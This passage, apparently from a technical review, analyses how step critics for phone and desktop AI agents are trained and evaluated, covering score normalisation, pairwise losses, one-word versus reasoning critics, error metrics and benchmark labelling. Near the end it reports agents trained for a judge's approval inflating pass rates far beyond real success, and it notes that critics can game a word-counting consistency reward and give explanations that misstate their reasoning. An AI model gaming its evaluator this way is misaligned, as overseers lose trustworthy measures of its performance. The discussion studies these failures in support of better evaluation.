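To get a score, Fan and colleagues take the probabilities of the two verdict tokens from ICM-r2 and renormalise them:

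$$s = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+P(\text{wrong})}$$

Normalizing the score over the verdict tokens prevents a candidate from scoring lower just because the model gave some probability to an irrelevant word. For a well-trained critic, this adjustment should be tiny. If a lot of probability falls on other tokens, the prompt probably doesn't match the training format.

Chen and colleagues describe ranking candidates by the logit for the positive token alone, which can give a different order from the renormalised score. Suppose one candidate has logits of 4.0 for "True" and 3.5 for "False", and another has 3.0 and 0.0. The first ranks higher on the "True" logit, but its renormalised score is 0.62 and the second candidate's is 0.95. The renormalised score is safer because a logit has no fixed meaning by itself. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged.

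Developers can also easily discard the score by accident. A model page hosted by FriendliAI, a company that runs AI models for developers, has example code for a critic with UI-Genie's two special tokens. The code generates one token and returns 1 for positive, 0 for negative and 0.5 for anything else. This is enough for a yes-or-no check, but if five of eight candidates receive a 1, the developer can't use these values to choose among them.

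Some commercial services don't provide token probabilities, and the fallback is to ask the model to state the probability as a number. Fan and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, using a scale from 0 to 100. It gave exactly 95 to 56% of the 107,767 actions it judged, and 85, 90, 95 or 100 to 82% of them, so many candidates tied.

A model not trained as a critic may also favour whichever answer the prompt lists first. Agnihotri and Kapoor ask their judge each question with the answers in both orders and average the results. This doubles the number of questions. Fine-tuning on balanced labels should make the averaging less necessary, since always preferring the first answer would be wrong half the time.

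### Full or low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. Low-rank fine-tuning keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is an original matrix, and $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. This saves a lot of memory. The limited size of the correction may also make memorising labels harder, though a long enough training run can still overfit.

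Dai and colleagues used this method for V-Droid, with a rank of 16 and a version of Llama-3.1-8B stored at 4 bits per weight. Training on the final 110,000 pairs still took 90 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, partly because they went through the data 20 times. Chen and colleagues made only two passes over 52,000 examples, or about 3,250 updates of 32 examples each, with a learning rate of 0.00001. Xiao and colleagues used the same learning rate and 160 examples per update.

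Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B and ran all their experiments on eight H100 processors. In the body of their paper, they don't give the learning rate or number of passes, or specify whether the fine-tuning was full or low-rank. Chen and colleagues' settings are a reasonable starting point for a similar critic, since their base model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, is built on Qwen2.5-VL. None of these teams compared full and low-rank fine-tuning on the same data, so the choice depends mostly on the available memory.

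### V-Droid's pairwise loss

V-Droid's verifier learns from comparisons instead of separate verdicts. Each training pair contains the labelled action $a^+$ and another action $a^-$ from the same screen. The verifier reads a separate prompt for each action, and a small trainable layer turns its outputs for the next token into a single number, $\tau$. The loss on the pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\tau(a^+)-\tau(a^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

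The loss is small when the labelled action scores well above the other one. Only the difference counts, as these scores for two taps on the settings screen show:

| Score for "Display" | Score for "Notifications" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 13.0 | 11.0 | 0.13 |
| −4.0 | −6.0 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.13 |

$\sigma(\tau(a^+)-\tau(a^-))$ estimates the probability that the first action is the labelled one, given that one of the two is, not the probability that either action is correct. Because the first three rows have the same loss, training doesn't determine the overall level of the scores on a screen. A score of 3.0 might belong to the best action on one screen and a bad one on another. Agnihotri and Kapoor likewise note that scores from reward models trained on comparisons are meaningful only within one prompt. Platt scaling is unlikely to fix this fully, since it applies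 the same two parameters to every screen, while the level may vary between screens.

Wu and colleagues rejected pairwise training for this kind of reason. A critic that compares two actions must rank one higher, even if both are useless. If an agent is already on the "Notifications" page and proposes tapping two different notification switches, a pairwise score will rank them but won't show that the agent should go back. V-Droid avoids some of this difficulty because "back" is always on its list of actions, but a critic that sees only another agent's proposals may not have "back" among them.

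Comparison has an advantage for ranking, though. Both actions in a pair share the same screen, goal and history, so the verifier can't lower its loss by learning that some screens or datasets have more mistakes than others. It has to find the difference between the actions. A critic trained on single steps can partly learn to predict how difficult the screen is, which helps it estimate risk but not choose between eight taps on the same screen.

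The pairwise loss also keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. Dai and colleagues found that their long training run widened this gap and made the verifier more robust in tests. If a critic's scores are supposed to be probabilities, training it for 20 passes over the data would seriously risk making it overconfident.

#### What the V-Droid experiments compare

Dai and colleagues compared their method with several alternatives on AndroidWorld. The trained systems all learned from the same 1,100 task steps:

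| How the system chooses an action | Model | Training | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each action separately (V-Droid) | Llama-3.1-8B | pairwise loss | 47.4% |
| Reads the list and picks a number | Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary fine-tuning | 35.8% |
| Writes out its reasoning and an action | Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary fine-tuning | 27.4% |
| Scores each action separately | Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0% |
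| Scores each action separately | GPT-4 | none | 34.5% |
| Writes an action | GPT-4 | none | 29.6% |

Dai and colleagues say the untrained Llama model got 0% because its scores were too close together to tell the actions apart. GPT-4 did much better, but it often gave high scores to several actions or low scores to all of them.

An untrained model would probably do less badly as an ordinary step critic than as V-Droid's verifier, because a step critic doesn't have to pick from the whole list of actions. If the verifier could never recover from a mistake, it would finish only about one ten-step task in a thousand, even if it chose correctly half the time.

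Training clearly matters, but the table doesn't show how much of V-Droid's success comes from the pairwise loss, because the system that picks a number from a list also differs from V-Droid in its input and number of training examples. Dai and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the extra examples, since a step with 50 actions produces 49 pairs. But the same step could also provide 50 separate examples for ordinary cross-entropy, one correct and 49 wrong, with extra weight on the correct one to restore the balance. Dai and colleagues did not test a verifier trained this way.

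Other parts of the system had effects of a similar size. Adding the examples that teach V-Droid to undo mistakes raised its success rate from 52.2% to 59.5%, while the average attempt grew from 10.3 to 11.6 steps. Replacing GPT-4's summary of earlier steps with a plain list of actions reduced success from 59.5% to 40.0%, although the verifier had not been retrained for the simpler history.

Anyone who already has V-Droid's data could easily run the missing comparison by training one verifier with each loss on the same lists of actions, then measuring how well each verifier ranks the actions and how often it rejects every action when none is good. Until then, the ordinary verdict loss is the more natural choice for a critic like ICM, which has to be able to reject all eight candidates. A system that must always pick an action from a complete list loses little by training on pairs.

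## Verdict alone or written reasoning first

ICM answers with one word, so it has to reach its judgment while it reads the prompt. A reasoning critic writes an analysis first. For the mistaken tap on "Notifications", it might write that the red circle is on the "Notifications" row, that tapping there will open the alert settings, and that dark mode is usually under "Display". Then it answers "wrong". A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing an analysis gives the critic more computation before it answers and lets it build on its intermediate conclusions.

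### GAIA's comparison

Wang and colleagues argue that judging a step is a quick recognition task and that reasoning gets in the way. To test this, they trained a reasoning critic, RCM, with the same inputs as ICM. They measured both critics' accuracy on steps from the test portions of AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, and used each one to guide UI-TARS 1.5 on GUI-Odyssey:

| Critic | Critic's accuracy | Right action type | Clicks on target | Step success |
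|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.1% | 44.6% | 32.9% |
| RCM (reasons first) | 70.82% | 75.6% | 49.2% | 44.1% |
| ICM (one word) | 83.19% | 78.2% | 52.9% | 47.8% |
| ICM-r2 (one word) | 83.56% | 80.2% | 53.5% | 50.2% |

ICM is 12 points more accurate than RCM, but its step success is only 3.7 points higher. RCM achieves three-quarters of ICM's improvement, partly because a critic's errors don't affect the outcome at steps where all eight candidates are right or all are wrong.

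The one-word critic may win because the tap is marked on the screenshot, which often leaves little to reason about. Writing adds a chance to go wrong, since a critic that mistakenly writes "the circle is on Display" will probably approve the tap. Wu and colleagues show examples in which GPT-4o misdescribes the screen and then gives the wrong verdict.

However, the two critics also had very different training. ICM learned from about 270,000 labelled steps by supervised training. RCM learned from 30,000 by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$. Training then makes the better responses more probable, in proportion to an "advantage":

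$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a critic writes six analyses of the "Notifications" tap and four end in the right verdict. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the four right analyses each have an advantage of +0.71 and the two wrong ones −1.41. If all six reach the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that step.

Wang and colleagues used fewer examples because reinforcement learning can work with less data. There is some support for this in mathematics, where a reasoning verifier called ThinkPRM outperformed models that had over 100 times as much human-labelled training data, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025). This shows that a reasoning critic can do well with little data, but not that RCM had enough. Wang and colleagues didn't train a one-word critic on the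 same 30,000 steps or a reasoning critic on the full set, so the gap could come from the reasoning, the training method or the amount of data.

The test labels may also favour ICM. They come from the same matching rules as the training labels, and ICM was trained on nine times as many examples, so it had more opportunity to learn the rules' mistakes.

### The appeal to human intuition

Wang and colleagues also cite research on people, including studies of motor skills, quick perceptual decisions and board-game experts who can find a good move at a glance. The experts' intuition comes from years of practice, so the natural parallel is a critic trained on a very large number of examples. ICM fits that description, but the comparison supports using 270,000 examples as much as it supports answering in one word.

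Another cited paper, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), is about the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar first idea keeps someone from noticing a better one. This effect is at least as much a reason to distrust first impressions as to distrust long deliberation. Experiments on critics are better evidence, because a neural network producing one token is not much like a person making a snap judgment.

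### How GUI-Critic-R1 learns to reason

The strongest argument for written reasoning comes from steps that the critic can't judge just from the button being pressed. Wanyan and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to take one video. It opens the camera, records a video, stops, and then proposes pressing the record button again. That is the right button for recording, but the history shows that the agent has already finished the task. Their critic, GUI-Critic-R1, writes out this reasoning and recommends ending the task.

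Each of the critic's responses describes the screen, predicts the action's result, explains whether the action is right, gives a verdict and suggests what to do. To teach this format, Wanyan and colleagues collected about 11,000 labelled steps and had GPT-4o and a large Qwen model write reasoning for them. They didn't show these models the right answers, because a model given the answer may justify it instead of working it out. They had the models try several times and kept responses whose verdict and suggestion were both right, which left reasoning for about 6,000 steps. The filter probably also removed many of the hardest steps, since it dropped any step the models couldn't solve.

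GUI-Critic-R1 first learned to imitate these examples and was then trained with GRPO. The verdict made up 80% of the reward, and the format and the suggestion made up 10% each. A language model checked whether the suggestion was similar to the recorded action. For the "Notifications" tap, a response that answers "incorrect" and suggests "Display" would score 1.0, while one that suggests the settings search box would score 0.9.

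Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify that small difference. If all six responses have the right verdict and format, and three suggest "Display", those three get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The critic then learns to prefer the demonstrator's route, even though the search box would also work.

Wanyan and colleagues tested different parts of the training on 656 human-checked phone steps with new instructions:

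| Training | Verdicts right | Suggestions right |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL 7B) | 54.9% | 43.1% |
| Examples only | 63.2% | 45.6% |
| Reinforcement only, no suggestion reward | 68.0% | 43.4% |
| Reinforcement only, with suggestion reward | 69.1% | 49.2% |
| Examples, then reinforcement without suggestion reward | 66.0% | 47.7% |
| Examples, then reinforcement with suggestion reward | 69.2% | 52.4% |

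They describe reinforcement learning alone as insufficient, but on this test it provided almost all of the improvement in verdicts. The examples mainly helped with suggestions. Wang and colleagues mention no reasoning examples in RCM's training, but given this result, their absence probably doesn't explain much of RCM's 12-point deficit on GAIA. However, examples helped GUI-Critic-R1 slightly more on a small set of steps from new apps.

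On AndroidWorld, GUI-Critic-R1 raised an agent's task success from 22.4% to 27.6%, which is six more tasks out of 116. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, used as the critic without this training, lowered it to 20.3%. A trained reasoning critic can be useful, but Wanyan and colleagues didn't compare it with a critic trained on the same steps to give only a one-word verdict.

### When the reason and the verdict disagree

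Wu and colleagues also trained their critic in two stages. In the first, it learned to write GPT-4o's explanation $r$ for a step $x$ and then the verdict $j$, with the loss

$$L=-\log P_\theta(r\mid x)-\log P_\theta(j\mid x,r)$$

The second term teaches the critic very little about judging steps. The critic can predict the verdict almost perfectly from an explanation ending in "this doesn't help the user", without using the screen. It therefore has to learn most of what it knows about judging from predicting the explanation, where the few words that determine the verdict are mixed with many routine ones. ICM's loss, by contrast, depends only on the judgment. Having to learn mostly from explanations may be one reason why about 310,000 examples raised the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' critic only from 58.27% to 63.14% on their human-labelled test.

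The second stage used reinforcement learning that rewarded the verdict directly. This raised accuracy to 68.02%, or 36 more correct verdicts out of 738. The critic caught more wrong steps but also rejected 25 more correct steps.

Wu and colleagues noticed during training that the critic sometimes wrote a reason supporting an action and then rejected the action. For example, it might write that tapping "Display" opens the page with the dark mode switch, then answer "No". Standard GRPO allows this because the reward depends on the verdict and format, but not on whether the explanation supports the verdict.

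They therefore added a consistency reward. A program counts approving expressions in the explanation, such as "valid" and "relevant", and disapproving ones, such as "incorrect" and "error". It labels the explanation "Yes" if there are more approving expressions and "No" if there are more disapproving ones. In a tie, another language model classifies the explanation. The critic earns the reward if its verdict matches the explanation's label. The weights are 0.9 for accuracy and 0.05 each for format and consistency.

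| Second stage | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 66.12% | 90.51% |
| With consistency reward | 65.31% | 99.59% |

Mismatches fell from 70 to 3, while correct verdicts fell by 6, which could easily be chance. The consistency figure is somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues measured it with the same rule they used as the reward. A critic can score well by learning to use the words the rule looks for, and the rule counts a sentence such as "this won't cause an error" as disapproval. Wu and colleagues also don't explain why the accuracy of 65.31% is 20 verdicts below the 68.02% they report for their final critic, which they describe as having the same training.

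Consistency between the critic's explanation and its verdict mainly helps by making the explanation usable. If the critic praises a tap but rejects it, the agent has no indication of what to change. But a consistent explanation can still be a false account of how the critic reached its verdict.

### What reasoning does to the score

When a critic reasons first, the probability of "correct" depends on the analysis it happened to write. The score that takes every possible analysis into account is

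$$P(\text{correct}\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(\text{correct}\mid x,r)$$

Suppose the agent proposes tapping "Accessibility", where some phones have a dark mode switch. In 60% of its analyses, the critic mentions this and then gives "correct" a probability of 0.98. In the other 40%, it writes that the switch must be under "Display" and gives 0.03. The average is 0.60, but a single analysis produces either 0.98 or 0.03, while a critic that outputs only a one-word verdict can give 0.60 directly.

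*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a problem with judges that write their reasons first. The judge commits to a verdict before it reaches the verdict token, which then "transcribes that commitment rather than deciding it".

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how writing out reasoning first affects models that judge chatbot replies. On one benchmark, GPT-4o spread its probability less widely over possible ratings when it reasoned first, with an average standard deviation of 0.039 instead of 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the judge rated replies and its average rating was used, leaving out the reasoning gave better accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. But reasoning usually helped when the judge had to pick the better of two replies directly.

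The remedy is to sample $M$ analyses and average their scores:

$$\hat s=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}P(\text{correct}\mid x,r_i)$$

In the "Accessibility" example, averaging eight analyses reduces the typical error from 0.47 to 0.16. But with eight candidate actions, the critic would have to write 64 analyses for one step.

Reading a verdict from the probabilities of a reasoning model's first token can be unreliable, because the model may not begin with a verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three Qwen3 judges didn't begin with one on 12% to 49% of the pairs of responses they compared. In those cases, verdicts forced from the first token mostly favoured whichever response came first. ICM should avoid this problem because it is trained to begin with the verdict. Developers who use a model without this training should check how often it begins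 with a verdict.

### Tokens and seconds

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict can write much more and take longer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists one comparison in which a direct judge writes 1 token and a reasoning judge writes about 900. In another pair of systems, judging 1,000 samples takes 18.7 seconds without reasoning and 92.5 seconds with it.

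For a phone critic, writing out the reasoning may add little arithmetic. The example screenshot has about 3,350 image patches, so 200 tokens of reasoning add around 6% to what the model has to process. The reasoning mainly adds waiting time, because the model has to write it one token at a time, whereas it can process the whole screenshot in parallel.

Lee and colleagues measured an average of 8.2 seconds per step for their agent alone and 14.8 seconds with GUI-Critic-R1. The extra 6.6 seconds includes second attempts by the agent after the critic rejects an action. This adds up to about 100 seconds over fifteen steps. ICM takes roughly half a second to judge one candidate, though on different hardware and with a different agent.

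*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers for maths solutions and found that the one that reasoned first needed nearly 76 times as much computation as the one that gave only a score. This is probably mostly because the reasoning verifier had 32 billion parameters and the other had 1.5 billion. When compared at the same ordinary compute budget, the small verifier combined with a majority vote gave better results, because the system could use the computation it saved to generate more candidate solutions. The reasoning verifier did better at very large budgets, once extra solutions had stopped helping much.

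### When every candidate is bad

More candidates don't help if the agent has misunderstood the task. Suppose it treats dark mode as a notification setting, and all eight of its proposals are taps on or near "Notifications". ICM may correctly reject all eight, but the system then executes the first one anyway. A reasoning critic can give the agent feedback that dark mode is a display setting, which can lead it to propose something different.

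But an agent that follows bad advice may abandon a good action. Even after full training, only 52.4% of GUI-Critic-R1's suggestions matched the recorded action on the 656 phone steps. Some of the others may have been valid alternatives, but many were probably wrong.

Lee and colleagues argue that scores can't help an agent find a better step when every candidate is poor, and report that two scoring critics barely helped their agents. Neither critic is a fair substitute for ICM, because both used a reasoning model without special training and chose between only two candidates. Written feedback didn't reliably help either. With Gemini-3-Flash as the agent, average task success over three benchmarks was 41.4% without a critic, 41.0% with the better scoring critic and 36.1% with GUI-Critic-R1, which gives written feedback. Lee and colleagues' own critic raised average success to 50.4%, but that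 critic also supplied the running summary of progress, which accounts for much of the gain on the website tasks.

A developer can also combine the two kinds of critic. The survey of reward models recommends using a scorer that needs little compute for most cases and a reasoning model for uncertain or high-stakes ones. On a phone, ICM could score every proposal, and the system could call a reasoning critic only when all the scores are low or when the action would delete something or spend money.

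### A fair test

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison, using text problems. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, they trained direct and reasoning verifiers under a common protocol. In mathematics, the reasoning verifiers did better. Across 14 subjects, a reasoning verifier that judged whole solutions was the most reliable of the four types tested, but one that judged each step was not competitive. They attribute its weak performance to noisy step labels from another model and to long solutions, in which errors in judging steps accumulate. They also found that keeping only the reasoning examples that agreed with the labels changed the mix of long and short solutions in the training data. A phone critic judges one step at a time, so accumulated errors matter less, but noisy labels and the changed mix of lengths could still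 affect it.

To settle whether phone critics should write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, an experiment would train two copies of Qwen2.5-VL 7B on the same labelled steps, with the same amount of computing. One copy would learn to give only the verdict, and the other would learn from reasoning examples and then reinforcement learning. Matching the computing matters because the second stage of Wu and colleagues' training, with 16 responses per step and three passes over the data, involved about 15 million written responses, far more work than one supervised pass over the same steps.

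The critics should also have equal time when guiding an agent, so the one-word critic could score extra candidates while the other writes its reasoning. People, rather than a matching rule, should label the test steps. The test should include near misses, such as a tap on the next row, and steps like the second video recording, where the answer depends on the history, because reasoning may well help with only one of these two kinds.

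Training a one-word critic on the same 30,000 steps as RCM would take far fewer resources and answer part of the question first. If the critic's accuracy stays close to 83%, the amount of data doesn't explain GAIA's result. If it falls to about 71%, reasoning probably wasn't what limited RCM's accuracy.

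## Measuring how good a critic is

Two critics that each judge 83% of steps correctly can make very different mistakes, because one may approve most bad actions while the other rejects many good ones. Their measured accuracy also depends on which steps are in the test and who labelled them.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A critic makes a false acceptance when it approves a wrong step, and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one. Suppose a test contains 50 steps of each kind:

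| | Critic says "correct" | Critic says "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong steps | 20 | 30 |

The critic's accuracy is 75%. It accepted 20 of the 50 wrong steps, a false acceptance rate of 40%, and rejected 5 of the 50 correct steps, a false rejection rate of 10%.

Many papers report the same results under other names. Recall is the share of correct steps that the critic accepts (90% here), and specificity is the share of wrong steps that it rejects (60% here). Precision is the share of accepted steps that are correct (45 of 65, or 69%). Negative predictive value is the share of rejected steps that are wrong (30 of 35, or 86%).

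Changing a critic's prompt can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B with two published prompts on human-labelled desktop steps from *CUARewardBench* (2025). Accuracy was similar, at 67.3% and 70.8%, but with the first prompt the model accepted 63.4% of the wrong steps and rejected 4.9% of the correct ones, while with the second it accepted 28.0% of the wrong steps and rejected 30.2% of the correct ones. The first prompt covers the attempt only up to the step in question, which is all a critic can see when it judges before execution. The second covers the whole attempt. *CUARewardBench* argues that the shorter view makes a critic more likely to accept actions that look reasonable but turn out to be harmful.

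### Why F1 hides a tendency to accept

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the example above it is 0.78. Now take a critic that always says "correct". Its recall is 1, because it accepts every correct step, and its precision is the base rate $b$, because it accepts everything else too. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

A critic that accepts every step never catches a mistake, but its F1 is 0.67 when half the steps are correct and 0.95 when 90% are. This is because F1 doesn't count the wrong steps that a critic correctly rejects.

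This affects published rankings. On OS-Critic Bench, where half the steps are correct, Wu and colleagues report accuracy and F1, from which the two error rates can be calculated:

| Critic | Accuracy | F1 | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 67.9% | 31% | 33% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | 68.8% | 70% | 11% |
| Always "correct" | 50.0% | 66.7% | 100% | 0% |

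GUI-Critic-R1 has a higher F1 than GPT-5, even though it misjudges 64 more of the 738 steps and labels 70% of the incorrect steps as correct.

One remedy is to calculate F1 for the wrong steps instead, so that a critic is rewarded for catching mistakes. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang et al., 2026) does this for its test set CUAStepBench, where only about 500 of the 5,634 steps are wrong. A critic that always says "correct" scores 0, and one that always says "wrong" scores about 0.16. This better measures how well a critic finds rare mistakes, but reporting the two error rates separately is still simpler.

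### Measures that use the score

Accuracy, F1 and the two error rates depend on the cut-off score below which the critic rejects a step, such as 0.50. Raising the cut-off reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. A ROC curve plots the share of correct steps accepted against the share of wrong steps accepted at every possible cut-off.

The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three correct steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.3. The correct step scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

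AUC can be misleading for a critic that has to choose between candidate actions. If the critic gives high scores on easy screens and low scores on hard ones, its AUC over a whole dataset may be good even if it can't tell which of eight taps on the same screen are correct. The developer of such a critic should also calculate AUC within each screen and average the results.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, and it doesn't measure calibration. Expected calibration error does, by grouping steps into bins by score and averaging the gap between each bin's mean score and its fraction of correct steps, weighted by the number of steps in the bin. Suppose one bin holds 60 steps with a mean score of 0.90, of which 80% are correct, and another holds 40 steps with a mean score of 0.30, of which 35% are correct. The error is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.05=0.08$.

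### The same critic with a weak and a strong agent

Suppose, for simplicity, that a critic with ICM's overall accuracy is right about 83% of correct steps and 83% of wrong ones. This is what happens over 1,000 steps with two different agents:

| | Agent right on 40% of steps | Agent right on 90% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps accepted | 332 | 747 |
| Correct steps rejected | 68 | 153 |
| Wrong steps rejected | 498 | 83 |
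| Wrong steps accepted | 102 | 17 |
| Share of rejected steps that were correct | 12% | 65% |
| Share of accepted steps that were wrong | 24% | 2% |

The critic's rejections are usually right when the agent is weak, but about two in three are false alarms when the agent is strong. False alarms make up a larger share because the strong agent takes nine correct steps for every wrong one, not because the critic has got worse.

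If the critic's accuracy on both kinds of step is $a$, the share of rejected steps that were correct is

$$\frac{b(1-a)}{b(1-a)+(1-b)a}$$

This equals one half when $a=b$, so a critic that is equally accurate on both kinds of step must be right more often than the agent for most of its rejections to be justified. For the strong agent, the critic's accuracy would have to rise from 83% to 98.5% to bring false alarms down to 12% of rejections.

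Raw accuracy doesn't reveal this problem either. With the strong agent, a critic that labels every step "correct" is 90% accurate, which is higher than 83%, but it detects no incorrect steps.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after a rejection. If the system simply picks another of the agent's candidates, that one may well be correct too, so the false alarm does little harm. If it asks the user for confirmation, the user is interrupted three or four times in a fifteen-step task, usually unnecessarily. Users would find this intolerable when changing a display setting but might accept it for payments, since the critic catches 83 of every 100 mistakes.

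About 91% of the steps in CUAStepBench are correct, so a judge that always said "correct" would be about 91% accurate. Wan and colleagues' trained judge caught 33.1% of the wrong steps, and 44.5% of the steps it flagged were actually wrong. These figures imply that it flagged about 4% of the correct steps and was about 90% accurate overall, slightly worse than always saying "correct". The judge had the advantage of seeing the whole attempt.

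Stronger agents may also make subtler mistakes, which would lower the critic's 83% accuracy on wrong steps. The same accuracy is therefore much less useful to a developer with a strong agent, and error rates measured with a weak agent may understate how often the critic errs with a strong one.

### How the test sets are built

The main test sets for step critics differ in whether a recorded action or a person decides what is correct:

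| Test set | Steps | Were the actions executed? | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA's test steps | from two public datasets | no | recorded action and matching rule |
| GUI-Critic-Test | 1,188 | only the demonstrators' | recorded action and rule, then human checks |
| OS-Critic Bench | 738 | no | human judgment |
| CUARewardBench | 346 | yes | human judgment |
| CUAStepBench | 5,634 | yes | human judgment |

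Wanyan and colleagues built GUI-Critic-Test from public recordings. They used the demonstrators' actions as correct examples and agents' actions that failed a matching rule as wrong ones. They acknowledge that such rules sometimes penalise correct actions, so they filtered the data with GPT-4o and then had people check the labels. The set has 656 phone steps with new instructions, 114 from new apps and 418 from websites.

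The test takes its correct steps from people and its wrong ones from agents, so a critic might learn to recognise who produced a step instead of judging whether it is correct. Fan and colleagues found that a rule using only the type of action got 63.6% on part of this test, which suggests that such shortcuts can account for much of a critic's score. Some parts of the test are also small. On the 114 steps from new apps, GUI-Critic-R1 beat the untrained model by just two steps.

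In OS-Critic Bench, Wu and colleagues avoid the shortcut by taking every proposed action from the same agent, Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The benchmark's human experts could also accept any valid route, not just the recorded one. But the mistakes all come from one fairly weak agent, and the set is small. The reported percentages imply 148 website steps, so an accuracy of 62% on websites has a margin of error of about eight points.

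The *CUARewardBench* team, at Tencent, took finished attempts by seven agents on OSWorld's desktop tasks. They define a step as correct if it raises the chance that the task will succeed:

$$p(\text{success}\mid \text{after the step}) > p(\text{success}\mid \text{before it})$$

and as wrong if it lowers the chance. They mostly left out redundant steps, which do neither, because annotators found them hard to identify reliably. This definition allows for alternative routes, but the chance of success depends on who carries on. Opening "Notifications" by mistake hardly matters to an agent that will go straight back, and ruins the task for one that won't.

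The annotators labelled only important steps, 182 good and 164 bad. They looked for good actions that were not obvious and bad ones that appeared reasonable. This makes the test hard, but a critic's error rates on it may differ from those on ordinary steps.

Wan and colleagues instead labelled every step in CUAStepBench's 278 attempts, which cover 177 applications on phones, websites and desktop computers. They deliberately kept attempts whose outcome their own system judged with low confidence. One annotator checked every label twice. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then flagged 51 labels as suspicious. Two annotators reviewed these, corrected 12 and discarded 7 cases.

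Human labels are not perfect either. Another expert, who judged the 278 finished attempts without seeing the labels, agreed with the final verdict 80.9% of the time. The rate for single steps may be different because the expert judged whole attempts, but a critic should not be expected to reach 100% on cases this ambiguous.

Labels on executed steps are also harder to use for evaluating a critic that judges before execution, because the annotator knows what happened next and the critic doesn't. If a button has a misleading name, the annotator may mark tapping it as wrong even though it was a reasonable choice beforehand.

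A critic can also reduce its errors by declining to judge some steps. *CUARewardBench* combined three judges and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. Precision was 81.7% and negative predictive value was 85.1%, but the figures imply that the judges agreed on only about 45% of the steps. Developers should therefore report how many steps a critic judged along with its accuracy.

### When the same rule labels and scores

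Wang and colleagues use recorded actions and matching rules to label ICM's training steps, to measure ICM's accuracy on test steps, and to score the agent that ICM guides. This makes the evaluation partly circular, because ICM can improve its results by learning which actions demonstrators tend to choose and the matching rules tend to accept.

Suppose an agent chooses a valid action at 70 of 100 steps, but at 10 of those it takes a different route from the demonstrator, so its step success is 60%. If a critic has learned the demonstrators' habits and switches 6 of those 10 steps to the recorded route, step success rises to 66%, even though the critic has prevented no mistakes. The choice between two Back buttons, where ICM-r2 matched the recording and ICM didn't, is a small example of this.

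The rule can also understate ICM's gain, because ICM gets no credit for replacing a wrong tap with a valid action that the demonstrator didn't use. But ICM was trained on the rule's labels, so its measured gain is probably too high overall. Nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from this. Testing on new apps wouldn't remove the problem, because habits such as using menus instead of search carry over from one app to another.

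Human labels on the test steps would remove the circularity from measuring the critic's accuracy. The guided agent can be judged by its task success in a live environment, where any route that completes the task counts. The two measurements can disagree. On the 656 phone steps in GUI-Critic-Test, Wanyan and colleagues found GPT-4o only about three points less accurate than GUI-Critic-R1. But on AndroidWorld, GPT-4o's criticism didn't raise the agent's success rate, while GUI-Critic-R1's raised it by about five points. Part of this gap may come from the critics' suggestions, which accuracy doesn't measure.

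The check matters even more if a developer trains an agent to win the critic's approval. Wan and colleagues trained agents on desktop tasks using several judges' verdicts on whole attempts. With one judge, CUAJudge, the share of attempts the judge passed rose by 30.1 percentage points during training, but the share that passed OSWorld's own checks rose by only 5.1, so relying on the judge's verdicts alone would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

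The programs that check live tasks make mistakes too. When Wan and colleagues compared such programs' verdicts with Codex's on about 1,000 finished attempts, the two disagreed on 71. A person who didn't know which verdict was which agreed with Codex on 48 of those. But these errors have a different source from those in ICM's training labels, so ICM could not have learned them in training.

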